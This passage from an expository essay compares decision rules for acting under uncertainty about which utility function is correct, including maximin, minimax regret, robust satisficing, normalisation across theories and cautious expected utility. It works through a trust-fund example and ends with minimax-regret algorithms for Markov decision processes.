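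A graph shows why this works in general. Each policy is a point, with its value under A on the horizontal axis and its value under B on the vertical axis. The agent can reach any point on the straight line between two policies by randomising between them, so the region of attainable points is convex. If the highest guarantee is v, no attainable point is above v on both axes. The points that are above v on both form another convex region. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap, and its slope gives the weights. For the trustees, the line runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which corresponds to equal weights.

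Maximin's choice can depend on whether randomising is allowed. Suppose the fund is a single painting that must go to one museum. Giving it to A scores 10 under one objective and 0 under the other, giving it to B does the reverse, and giving it to a third museum scores 3 under both. Without randomising, maximin chooses the third museum. Maximising a weighted average never does, because A or B averages at least 5 whatever the weights. If the trustees may toss a coin between A and B, they can guarantee an expected score of 5 under either objective, so maximin no longer chooses the third museum.

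Averaging utility functions produces a single combined objective, so whenever the theorem applies, a maximin agent's policy is also optimal for some agent with a single objective.

The worst-case weights depend on the options, however, whereas an averager's weights are its credences, which stay the same when the options change. When B can produce 20, the worst-case weights become 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, just enough to cancel the higher stakes. A maximin agent may therefore seem to have a different composite objective in each separate decision.

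A policy can also be optimal for the worst-case weights without being robust. With weights of one half each, the even split scores 5, but so does giving everything to A, which achieves nothing if the founder meant B. If the trustees told an assistant to maximise the equally weighted objective, it could do so perfectly and still give them no protection. We should expect such ties, because the opponent does the most damage by making the agent's specialised options equally attractive.

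In the case with 20 at stake, maximin and minimax regret lead to the same composite objective but to opposite divisions of the money, so the outcome depends on how the tie is broken. The theorem applies to regrets too, because the best available value under each objective is a constant, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average value. The worst-case weights for regret are also 2/3 and 1/3, and under these weights every division of the money scores 20/3. If returns diminish, as in the earlier example where a share x produces 10√x, the tie disappears. With equal weights, the even split is then the only optimum, so an agent that maximised the composite objective would choose the robust policy without aiming for robustness.

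Dennis and colleagues prove that, for finite problems, almost any rule can be represented as averaging if the weights may change from one policy to the next. One policy totally dominates another if its worst result beats the other's best. Any ranking of deterministic policies that respects total domination, and treats policies with the same certain result as equal, matches the order of their averages under some such weights. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same construction for sets of reward functions. But weights that depend on the policy do not define a single objective, so this result reveals little about what the agent is pursuing. The minimax theorem is more informative because its weights are the same for every policy the agent compares.

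### Maximin and the status quo

Critics usually complain that maximin is too cautious. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (Manski, 2024) gives an unusually clear example in which the unknown is a set of utility functions.

A planner wants to maximise average welfare and must choose between the status quo and a proposed policy. Each person's utility lies between 0 and 1, and utilities are comparable between people. The planner can observe how well people do under the status quo but not under the proposal. However, in a compulsory vote between the two, everyone voted for the policy that was better for them.

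Suppose everyone's utility under the status quo is 0.4 and 60 per cent vote for the proposal. Under the proposal, its supporters would have utilities between 0.4 and 1, and its opponents between 0 and 0.4. Average welfare could therefore be as low as 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 or as high as 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The status quo, at 0.4, lies between these limits, so the planner cannot tell which policy is better.

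A maximin planner compares 0.24 with 0.4 and keeps the status quo. If 99 per cent had voted for the proposal, the lower limit would be 0.396, still below 0.4. Manski proves that the planner always keeps the status quo, whatever the referendum result, because the supporters might gain almost nothing and the opponents might lose everything.

Under minimax regret, the planner could lose up to 0.76 − 0.4 = 0.36 by keeping the status quo and up to 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16 by adopting the proposal, so the planner adopts it. The rule favours the proposal whenever its vote share exceeds average welfare under the status quo. If that welfare is 0.4, a vote of 45 per cent is enough, but if it is 0.7, 60 per cent is too little. This seems sensible, since people who are already doing well have less to gain and more to lose.

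A Bayesian planner, who maximises expected welfare using their credences, would make the minimax-regret choice in this problem if their expectation for the proposal were the midpoint of the two limits, here 0.5. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern for medical and social treatments whose effect is known only to lie between two limits. If the decision-maker cannot randomise and the limits lie on either side of zero, the minimax-regret choice is to treat when the midpoint is positive.

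*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) notes that minimax regret policies often randomise when the agent is allowed to. If Manski's planner adopts the proposal with probability p, the largest possible expected regrets are 0.36(1 − p) and 0.16p. Setting p ≈ 0.69 makes these equal and reduces the largest expected regret from 0.16 to about 0.11, though few governments would want to settle a referendum by chance.

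In operations research, *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) warns that maximin decisions can become excessively conservative when the set of possible utility functions is large. Adding a utility function to the set can lower a policy's worst value but never raise it. Suppose the trustees notice a third possible purpose, D, on which the whole unit would produce only 1. Under maximin, they would give five sixths of the money to D to bring all three purposes to the same level, and the guarantee would fall from 5 to 0.83. Under minimax regret, they would give D nothing, because neglecting it loses at most 1.

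The Hurwicz criterion softens maximin by scoring a policy by a weighted average of its worst and best values, with weight α on the best. For the trustees, giving everything to A scores 10α and the even split scores 5, so they commit to one purpose if α exceeds one half. But they would then have no more reason to choose A than B, and they have no basis for choosing α.

### When success is possible

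Dennis and colleagues preferred regret for a practical reason. They were training artificial agents on mazes that another program designed. A program trained to minimise the agent's score can do so by walling off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze. They therefore rewarded the program for regret, which they measured by comparing the agent's score with that of a second agent in the same maze. An impossible maze produces no regret because both agents fail.

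They also prove that minimax regret leads to success whenever success is possible, under three assumptions:

- Every result falls into one of two bands, success or failure.
- The gap between the bands is wider than either band.
- Some policy succeeds in every environment where any policy could.

To prove this, call the gap C. The policy in the third assumption always has a regret below C. Where success is possible, it succeeds, so its regret is less than the width of the success band. Where success is impossible, every policy fails, so its regret is less than the width of the failure band. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least C, so it cannot minimise maximum regret.

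Maximin does not guarantee this. In one of the paper's examples, a first policy scores 0 in each of two environments, while a second scores 100 in one and −1 in the other, where success is impossible. Maximin selects the first policy, which gives up 100 in one environment to avoid losing 1 in the other. The first policy's largest regret is 100 and the second's is 1.

Another example is meant to show a problem with averaging. A safe policy scores 75 in each of five environments, where 75 counts as a success. Five other policies each score 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. For any credences over the environments, at least one of these five has an average of 80 or more, so someone who maximises the average risks failing outright. The safe policy has a regret of 25 in every environment, while each of the others has a regret of 100 in the environment where it fails.

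This last result no longer holds if the agent can randomise. An agent that picks one of the five risky policies at random has an expected score of 80 in every environment, so its largest regret is 20. It would beat the safe policy on minimax regret despite failing one time in five. The theorem still holds because its first assumption rules out expected scores between the two bands, which randomising produces. But its guarantee of success then covers only agents that do not randomise, even though the minimax theorem generally requires randomising.

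The unknown in these examples is the environment, but the proof uses only a table of policies and possibilities, so it also holds if each column is an objective. The third assumption is harder to meet in that case. An agent in a maze can see the walls and adapt, so one policy may well solve every maze that has a solution. The trustees have no similar evidence about which objective is correct. If success means achieving at least 6, they can succeed under A or under B but not under both, so the theorem does not apply. It is more useful when objectives are compatible, for example when two readings of a deed both require the same building to stay standing.

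### When the set contains opposites

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves a limit on what any policy can achieve in the worst case. The result uses proportional regret, which is regret divided by the difference between the best and worst values available under the same utility function. Proportional regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst, and it does not change if the utility function is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added.

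Suppose the uncertainty set contains both a utility function and its reverse, so that whatever one ranks highest the other ranks lowest. A policy with proportional regret r under the first has proportional regret 1 − r under the second. At least one of these is one half or more, so every policy loses at least half of what is at stake under some utility function in the set, provided the agent's choices matter.

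The trustees already face this limit. If they spend the whole fund now, its value under B is always 10 minus its value under A, so the two objectives are exact opposites, and the even split achieves the best possible worst case of one half. Turner shows that the limit also holds for any set containing every reward function with values between two numbers a and b. Such a set always includes opposites, so an agent that knows almost nothing about its objective cannot do well in the worst case.

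Policies still differ in their worst cases. Giving everything to A has a worst proportional regret of 1, twice that of the even split. But robustness is worth much less when the set of utility functions is very broad, and the set is often broader than it should be. The trustees do not know which purpose the founder had in mind, but they have no reason to think the founder wanted to harm A, so they can leave out utility functions that reward harming A. By contrast, a board divided between supporters and opponents of a new road does hold opposite objectives, and no policy will satisfy both sides.

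Turner's limit also assumes that the agent never learns more. If someone can correct the agent after t steps, and the agent can always return to its starting point within k steps, its worst proportional regret is at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ, where γ is the factor by which it discounts each further step. With γ = 0.99 and t + k = 10, this bound is about 10 per cent. The result requires a supervisor who can replace the agent's policy with any other, which Turner acknowledges is optimistic. If the agent must make an irreversible choice before it is corrected, the correction may be useless.

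### Good enough under most objectives

A decision-maker may care more about doing acceptably in most cases than about the worst case. Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the American research organisation RAND, is based on this idea. In an early application, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 plausible sets of assumptions. They looked for a policy with low regret across the range, and found that the combination could do better than the tax alone under certain conditions.

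In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether robust satisficing is a defensible rule of rational choice. Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret across many plausible futures, "using different value measures". For simplicity, Mogensen and Thorstad leave out the different value measures and focus on unknown facts, but most of their argument applies equally well to a set of utility functions.

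The argument treats each member of the set as a voter. One could choose the policy that the most members rank best, which amounts to plurality voting. (My Favourite Option does the same with credences in place of votes.) If 60 per cent of the members favour combining a tax with a subsidy and 40 per cent favour the tax alone, the combination wins. But if the combination is replaced with two versions that differ slightly in the size of the subsidy, and the 60 per cent divide equally between them, the tax alone wins by 40 to 30 to 30, although it is no better a policy than before. Analysts can always divide a policy into several versions, so a rule that is sensitive to this is a poor guide.

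Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which voters support every option they find acceptable. If one version of the combined policy is acceptable under a utility function, the other usually is too, so the two versions do not split the vote. If the threshold is a fixed level of value, removing another option from the menu cannot make a winning option lose.

Regret does not have this property, because it depends on the best option available. Suppose a donor offers the trustees a bonus if they give the entire fund to B, which would then produce 13 if the founder meant B. Trustees who follow minimax regret and do not randomise will turn the offer down, because accepting it would lead to a regret of 10 if the founder meant A. But the rejected offer still raises the regret of every other division if the founder meant B, so they reduce A's share from 50 to 35 per cent. With a fixed threshold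 of 5, they would still split the fund evenly.

Lempert and colleagues define satisfactory results in terms of regret because decision-makers do not want to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think that avoiding spoiler effects matters more, and they add that a catastrophe is no less catastrophic when no better option existed. A runaway greenhouse effect would be a disaster even if it were unavoidable. This is persuasive for threats to human survival but less so for ordinary decisions, where what counts as good enough often depends on what was possible. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that some other voting methods might beat approval voting and need no threshold.

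Whether satisficing favours hedging depends on the threshold, and a small change in it can reverse the answer. If the trustees regard 5 as good enough, only the even split is satisfactory under both objectives. If they insist on 6, no policy is satisfactory under both, and the even split is satisfactory under neither, so they should commit to A or to B.

At a threshold of 4, holding the money and splitting it later is satisfactory under both objectives. Splitting it now is also satisfactory, and is better under both. Robust satisficing is therefore the only one of the three rules that could lead the trustees to hold money they will never learn how to use, and only because it does not distinguish between options that are good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad propose treating robust satisficing as a requirement, then choosing among the options that meet it on other grounds, such as excluding any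 option that is worse than another in every case, which would rule out holding.

A deeper worry is that "most of the set" has no meaning until we say how much each member counts, and weights that add up to 1 look very much like credences. If the trustees count each reading of the deed equally, they seem to have given each a credence of one half, after saying that they could not assign credences. They would then be averaging again, with a utility of 1 for every satisfactory result and 0 for every other. Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that weights are probabilities only if exactly one member of the set is correct. This could work for a divided board, whose weights are shares of influence, but not for the trustees, because their founder meant either A or B.

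## How the scales of different utility functions are compared

The trustees' table assumes that the whole unit of money does as much good under purpose A as under purpose B, but nothing in the deed establishes this. Each column represents preferences among lotteries. Multiplying a column by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves those preferences the same but may change the trustees' decision.

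### Common units and common zeros

Suppose again that no letter can come and that a share x of the money goes to A. The utility is 10x if the founder meant A and 10(1 − x) if the founder meant B. Dividing every B utility by ten changes the second figure to 1 − x, but anyone who was sure of B would still make the same choices.

Under maximin, the trustees set 10x equal to 1 − x and give A 1/11 of the money. Under minimax regret, they set the regrets, 10(1 − x) and x, equal and give A 10/11. As when B's stakes doubled, maximin favours the purpose where money achieves less, while minimax regret favours the one with more to lose. The expected value becomes 6x + 0.4(1 − x), which is highest when A gets everything.

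Adding 20 to each of the original B utilities makes the B column run from 20 to 30, while the A column still never goes above 10. The worst value of any division is therefore 10x, and the maximin choice is now to give all the money to A. The regrets do not change, because the best available value under B also rises by 20. The expected value of every division rises by 8, so their order stays the same.

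| Rule | Share to A originally | B utilities divided by ten | 20 added to B utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimax regret | 50% | 91% | 50% |
| Maximin | 50% | 9% | 100% |

Expected value escapes the division by ten only because A was already ahead. To see what it needs in general, replace each uᵢ with kᵢuᵢ + cᵢ. The expected value of a policy becomes

Σᵢ pᵢkᵢEUᵢ(π) + Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ

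The second sum is the same for every policy, so it does not affect how the policies rank. The multipliers kᵢ can affect the ranking unless they are all equal, and they do so in the same way as credences. For example, dividing the B utilities by ten has the same effect as cutting the credence in B from 0.4 to about 0.06. An observer who saw only the trustees' choices therefore could not tell a low credence in B from a small unit for the B utilities.

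Adding a constant to one utility function leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only if the agent cannot influence which objective is correct. If the trustees could persuade a living founder to switch from A to B, adding 20 to every value in the B column would give them a reason to do so.

Averaging and minimax regret need a common unit but no common zero. Maximin needs both, because it compares a level under one objective with a level under another. Robust satisficing also needs both if it uses a single threshold for every objective, but neither if the analyst sets a separate threshold for each. My Favourite Theory needs neither, and nor does bargaining, which multiplies gains over a fallback.

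The choice of zero point can even determine whether a maximin agent keeps its money. If there is a 50% chance that a letter comes, the trustees can guarantee 6 by holding the money and splitting it if no letter comes, while no immediate gift guarantees more than 5. If we add 20 to the B column, giving everything to A immediately guarantees 10, while holding the money guarantees at most 8.

### Taking the scale from the objectives themselves

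Two objectives sometimes share enough content to be put on a common scale, as when two moral views agree about the value of one patient's welfare. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney thinks the general methods proposed so far have apparently fatal flaws, and looks instead for classes of theories whose shared principles are strong enough to support a comparison.

But matching two theories at a point where they agree can give one much more influence than the other. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* considers an agent who thinks average utilitarianism much more likely than total utilitarianism. Suppose the agent matches the theories on worlds containing one person, where the total and the average are the same. In a world of billions, the total changes by billions of units when the average changes by one, so the agent will follow total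 utilitarianism in almost every decision that affects the size of the population. If the agent instead matches the theories on worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will dominate these decisions.

In another of the paper's examples, an agent is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001 per cent to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value under both views, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing about 10⁹⁴ lives, so the agent must not lie even to save everyone on Earth.

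The paper's answer is a principle of "equal say", under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. Normalisation tries to achieve this by giving every utility function the same spread. An obvious objection is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If little is at stake under a theory, perhaps it should have little influence. Its authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They also describe a more modest aim of finding a principled scale for cases where no true comparison exists. Equal say is easier to defend for a divided board, whose members are people with claims to influence, than for trustees who are unsure what one founder meant.

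### Range normalisation

Range normalisation sets the worst option at 0 and the best at 1 under every utility function:

u*(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

It cancels both changes we made to the B column, so the trustees return to their original answers. Like bargaining, it would also cancel a real difference in stakes.

When the trustees apply this scaling to the options they have, the best available value is the same under every utility function, so maximin and minimax regret always agree. Both rules then minimise the largest proportional regret, the measure that Turner used.

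Economists have used this scale to combine the preferences of different people. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, start from Kenneth Arrow's conditions for turning individual rankings into a social one. One condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens argue that this condition must be dropped, because we can't tell from preferences alone whether Ann prefers tea to coffee more strongly than Bob does unless we look at how both of them rank other things. They then show that the only method satisfying weakened versions of Arrow's conditions is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them up. Under this method, people don't gain influence by feeling more strongly about everything.

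The scale depends only on the two extremes, so it can badly distort everything in between. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Sophie, who has credence 0.99 in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Her remaining credence of 0.01 is in an absolutist theory on which acts are either permitted or forbidden. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying.

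Under the absolutist theory, lying takes Sophie from 1 to 0. Suppose her family has four members and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. Saving them is worth 4 out of a range of 20 billion, or 0.0000000002. She must tell the truth unless her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion. The range is also undefined for any theory that lacks a best or a worst outcome, such as a form of utilitarianism with no upper limit on value.

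### Variance normalisation

The paper favours giving every theory's values the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. This means dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

Suppose, for example, that there are 100 equally weighted options. A theory that puts half of them at 0 and half at 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. A theory that puts one at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.07. After variance normalisation, the gap between best and worst is 2 under the first theory and about 14 under the second. A theory like Sophie's absolutism therefore loses much of the advantage it had when both gaps were 1.

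One argument for this method is geometric. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are the values it gives them. A theory that gives both options the same value has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the line of these theories. If one theory gives the values −4 and 1, each is 2.5 from their mean. If another gives 3 and 4, each is 0.5 from their mean, and the theory's point is one fifth as far from the line. For any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values.

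But the argument relies on straight-line distance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference on any single axis, the same reasoning supports range normalisation. The paper concedes that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

A separate argument for variance normalisation is based on voting power. For an agent that does not yet know how its credence will be divided among theories, a theory's voting power is how much the agent's decision would improve, by that theory's standards, if the theory received a tiny amount of extra credence. Variance normalisation is the only method that gives every theory equal voting power, provided the agent uses the same scale to choose and to measure the improvement. If voting power is instead the chance of changing the decision, regardless of how much the change matters, the argument favours a different method, which equalises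 the average gap between pairs of options.

Whether variance normalisation gives sensible advice depends on which options are included in the calculation. A narrow version rescales the theories for each new decision. When there are only two options, it makes the gap between them the same size under every theory, so the option with more credence behind it is chosen. This brings back the cycles that affect My Favourite Option, and it is also why Gustafsson can extend his objection to variance normalisation. In his example of the agent that reads a new argument, the theory the argument counts against has three times as much at stake, but narrow normalisation removes this difference. The agent therefore always follows its new favourite, as it would under My Favourite Theory.

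*Statistical normalization methods* therefore recommends a broad version, with one fixed scale based on all the decisions the agent might face, each weighted by how likely it seemed before the agent learned anything. This lets a lie matter more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian. Hardly anyone could calculate such a scale, but the paper offers it as an account of what makes a choice correct, which need not be usable as a practical procedure.

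Even a fixed scale can override a comparison that nobody disputes. Suppose an agent is evenly split between counting only human welfare and counting human and animal welfare equally. Both views put the same value on human welfare, so the agent should give a unit of animal welfare half the weight of a unit of human welfare. Now suppose that, across all the decisions the agent might face, human welfare has a standard deviation of 3 and animal welfare, which varies independently, has one of 4. The human-only view has a standard deviation of 3 and the inclusive view has one of √(3² + 4²) = 5. After normalisation, the relative weight of animal welfare is

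(1/5) / (1/3 + 1/5) = 3/8

If the standard deviation for animals were 40, the weight would fall to about 7 per cent. Each unit of animal welfare therefore counts for less when more is at stake for animals. This weighting may suit someone who wants to limit the influence of high-stakes theories, but it poorly reflects what those theories imply.

### Cautious expected utility

For choices about money, an agent can avoid normalising altogether. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, describe an agent with a set W of possible utility functions, all of which rise with money. For each function v, the agent finds the certainty equivalent of a lottery p, which is the sum of money that would be exactly as good as p if the agent had it for certain:

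c(p, v) = v⁻¹(Eₚ(v))

Here Eₚ(v) is the expected utility of p under v, and v⁻¹ converts utility back into money. The agent values the lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent:

V(p) = inf c(p, v), taken over every v in W

(For a finite set, "inf" means the minimum.) If we multiply v by a positive number or add a constant, the lottery's expected utility and the utility of its equivalent sum change in the same way, so the certainty equivalent stays the same.

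The earlier lottery ticket, with prizes of $100, $200 and $300, has a certainty equivalent of $180 if utility equals dollars and about $170 if utility equals the square root of dollars. A cautious agent that is unsure which function is right values the ticket at the lower amount, so it would rather have $175 for certain.

Maccheroni's rule instead ranks each option by its lowest expected utility. With the unscaled functions, the square root always gives the lower number, and the agent again prefers the $175. But if we multiply the square-root function by 100, the straight-line function gives the lower number, and the agent switches to the ticket.

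The axiom behind the cautious rule is negative certainty independence. If a lottery p is at least as good as a sure sum x, then mixing both with any third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves p's mixture at least as good as x's. The idea is that certainty adds to x's appeal, and mixing can remove that advantage over p. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent follows the cautious rule for some set of utility functions if and only if its preferences satisfy this axiom and three standard ones: they are complete and transitive, they are continuous, and they favour more money over less.

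The axiom allows a pattern of choices that ordinary expected utility rules out. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. More than half took the certain $3,000 and then the 20 per cent chance of $4,000. This violates the independence condition, because the second pair is the first with a three-quarters chance of getting nothing mixed into each option. Under the cautious rule, two utility functions are enough to reproduce these choices, as long as neither gives the lowest certainty equivalent for every lottery. If one function always gives the lowest, as the square root does for the ticket, the agent behaves as if that were its only utility function.

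The rule can also describe an agent that cannot rank some options and so follows the principle "when in doubt, go with certainty". In this model, certainty means a sure amount of money.

### Buying and selling mugs

*Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) extends the rule to bundles of money and goods, which the agent evaluates as gains or losses from its current position. For each utility function, the agent finds the sum of money exactly as good as the bundle, and it again values the bundle at the lowest of these sums. The axiom is the same except that p may now include goods, while the sure outcome x must still be money.

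Suppose a mug is worth $1 under one utility function and $2 under another. A cautious agent would pay at most $1 for the mug, in case it is worth only that, but would ask at least $2 to sell it, in case it is worth that much. This gap is the endowment effect, the common finding that people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a cautious agent's selling price is never below its buying price if its set of utility functions treats gains and losses symmetrically. The selling price is strictly higher whenever two functions in the set disagree about what the good is worth.

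Most economists explain the endowment effect by saying that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If so, people who show the effect should also tend to refuse bets with equal chances of winning and losing the same amount. Two earlier studies found a mild correlation of this kind, but Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues found no positive relationship in four large representative samples. The cautious model is consistent with this, because a person can be unsure how to price a mug without being unsure how to weigh gains against losses.

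The model also predicts a larger gap between buying and selling prices for goods that are harder to price. A review of 45 studies found the largest gaps for public and non-market goods, smaller ones for ordinary goods and the smallest for forms of money. In other experiments, the gap shrank when people learned that the market price lay between typical buying and selling prices. But the axiom rules out the opposite of the certainty effect, which Kahneman and Tversky found for losses, although a later large replication did not confirm that finding.

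Like the trustees under maximin, a cautious agent may prefer a coin toss between two things it values equally to either one alone. In a working version of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2022) add a chocolate bar that is worth $1 when the mug is worth $2, and $2 when the mug is worth $1. Either item alone has a cautious value of $1, but a coin toss between them has a cautious value of $1.50.

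### The yardstick effect

Certainty equivalents remove the need to normalise, but the agent has to choose what to measure them in. Suppose a mug is worth $4 under one utility function and $10 under another, and a cautious agent must choose between a mug and $7.

| Option and yardstick | If a mug is worth $4 | If a mug is worth $10 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, in dollars | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| $7, in dollars | 7 | 7 | 7 |
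| Mug, in mugs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $7, in mugs | 1.75 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The agent takes the $7 if utility is measured in dollars but the mug if it is measured in mugs, even though the utility functions and the degree of caution are the same. The same reversal occurs for any sum between $4 and $10, because caution lowers the value of everything except the good used as the unit of measurement.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that choosing money is "not entirely without loss". They use it because their axiom gives sure sums of money a special status, but they note that any other good would do if its exchange rate with money were certain, as with dollars and euros. Money's special status is a reasonable assumption about shoppers, who are used to thinking in prices, but an agent deciding what it ought to promote would need a separate argument for it.

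The choice of unit also affects averaging, but in the opposite direction. Suppose the mug is worth $4 under one function and $10 under the other, and the agent has equal credence in the two. If the agent is offered $6 or the mug and measures value in dollars, the mug averages 7, so the agent takes the mug. Measured in mugs, the $6 is worth 1.5 or 0.6, which averages 1.05, so the agent takes the money. Choosing a unit amounts to choosing a normalisation, since it fixes whether a dollar or a mug has the same utility under both functions.

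The same issue has divided economists who add up benefits to different people. Brekke (1997), in *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis*, points out that people who value money least need the largest sums to express a given benefit, so adding up sums of money favours them. Johansson (1998), in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, replies that a properly conducted analysis gives the same answer in any unit, but admits that such an analysis requires knowing the social value of an extra pound to each person, which nobody can observe. Fleurbaey and Hammitt, in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, argue that adding up unweighted willingness to pay leads to intransitive rankings whatever the unit. For an agent that averages utility functions, the equivalent of Johansson's social values would be the common scale it lacks.

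No yardstick can make a cautious agent prefer an option that is worse under every utility function in a finite set, because that option is also worth less of the yardstick under every function. Measuring policies in money would therefore not lead the trustees to hold their fund when no letter can come. But when the functions disagree about a trade, a cautious agent that measures value in money will tend to keep its money. This comes from the choice of yardstick, not from how many things money can buy, since the same agent would tend to keep its mugs if it measured value in mugs.

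## Computing robust policies for decisions made in sequence

So far the trustees have divided one fund once. Many decisions come in sequences, where each choice affects which choices come later, and the number of policies soon becomes too large to list. An agent with five possible actions in each of ten situations has 5¹⁰ policies, or nearly ten million, even without randomising. Computer scientists can search for a robust policy without listing them all, and they have recently also studied when several specialised policies would be better than one robust policy.

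### Policies as visit frequencies

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. The state and action together determine a reward and the probability of each possible next state, regardless of what happened earlier. In a factory, the state might be a machine's condition and the actions might be to run, repair or replace it. The agent discounts rewards by a factor γ, which is less than 1, for each step of delay.

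In a reward-uncertain process, the agent knows the states, actions and probabilities but knows only that the reward function lies in a set R. Often R is defined only by a lower and an upper bound on each reward. Each reward function in R gives one candidate utility function, so R determines the uncertainty set. All these functions are assumed to share a common scale.

Suppose the trust now receives one unit of income every year for ever, and the trustees must spend each unit on A or B in the year it arrives. A unit spent on the purpose the founder meant produces 1, and γ is 0.9. Always choosing the right purpose is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the same as before.

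We can describe any policy by its visit frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted:

f(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The trustees have only one state, so two numbers are enough to describe each policy. Always paying A gives (10, 0), and tossing a coin each year gives (5, 5). Alternating between the two recipients, starting with A, gives about (5.26, 4.74).

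Since taking the same action in the same state always earns the same reward, a policy's value is the sum of each reward times its frequency, or r·f. Alternating is worth 5.26 if the founder meant A, which makes the rewards (1, 0), and 4.74 if the founder meant B, which makes them (0, 1).

Not every list of numbers describes a policy. The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability α of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it:

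Σₐ f(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) f(s, a)

Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations correspond to a policy. Dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there. The agent can therefore search over f rather than over policies directly, which is easier because both the value and the constraints are linear in f.

An agent that maximises the average across objectives gains the most from this, because it can average the reward functions into one and solve an ordinary Markov decision process with known rewards, for which fast methods exist.

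### Searching for the smallest regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2009, were among the first to apply minimax regret to this problem. The agent chooses f to minimise its largest shortfall from any rival policy g under any reward function in R:

minimise over f: max (r·g − r·f), with the maximum over every g and every r in R

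Their algorithm treats this as a game against an opponent who chooses both r and g, but it considers only a few of the opponent's possible moves at a time:

1. Start with a short or empty list of pairs (g, r). Find the policy f whose largest regret is smallest if the opponent can use only pairs on the list.
2. Hold f fixed and find the pair that gives it the largest regret when the opponent can use any policy and any reward function in R.
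3. If this regret is no larger than the figure from step 1, stop. Otherwise add the new pair to the list and return to step 1.

The trustees' list starts empty, so they can start with any policy. Suppose they start with always paying A. The opponent's best reply is to pair purpose B with the policy of always paying B, which gives a regret of 10. With that pair on the list, step 1 selects always paying B, which has no regret against the list. The opponent then replies with purpose A and always paying A, again giving a regret of 10. With both pairs on the list, step 1 selects (5, 5), with a regret of 5. The opponent cannot find a pair that gives a higher regret, so the search ends.

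Step 1 is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Step 2 is much harder because the opponent chooses r and g together and the score multiplies them. Regan and Boutilier use a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, and the computing time rises steeply with the number of states. They also tried allowing fractional values for these variables, which is much faster. On random test problems, this changed the calculated minimax regret by well under 10 per cent on average.

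Other methods face the same difficulty. Oh and Kim (2012) report in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* that Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. A method that solved every case quickly could therefore be used to solve a large class of other problems quickly, and most researchers believe those problems have no fast solution.

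The trustees avoid this difficulty because they have only two reward functions to consider. For any policy, the worst reward function is always at a corner of R, so a single linear program could find the answer given a list of the corners. But if R consists of separate bounds on 50 rewards, it has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. Maximin is much easier to compute over the same set because the opponent chooses only r, not a rival policy as well.

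Working backwards one step at a time, as one would if the rewards were known, can undervalue a policy because it lets the opponent choose a different reward function at each step. If the trustees alternated between paying A and B, the opponent could claim each year that the founder meant the other purpose. The policy would then seem to achieve nothing, although it achieves at least 4.74 whichever purpose the founder meant.

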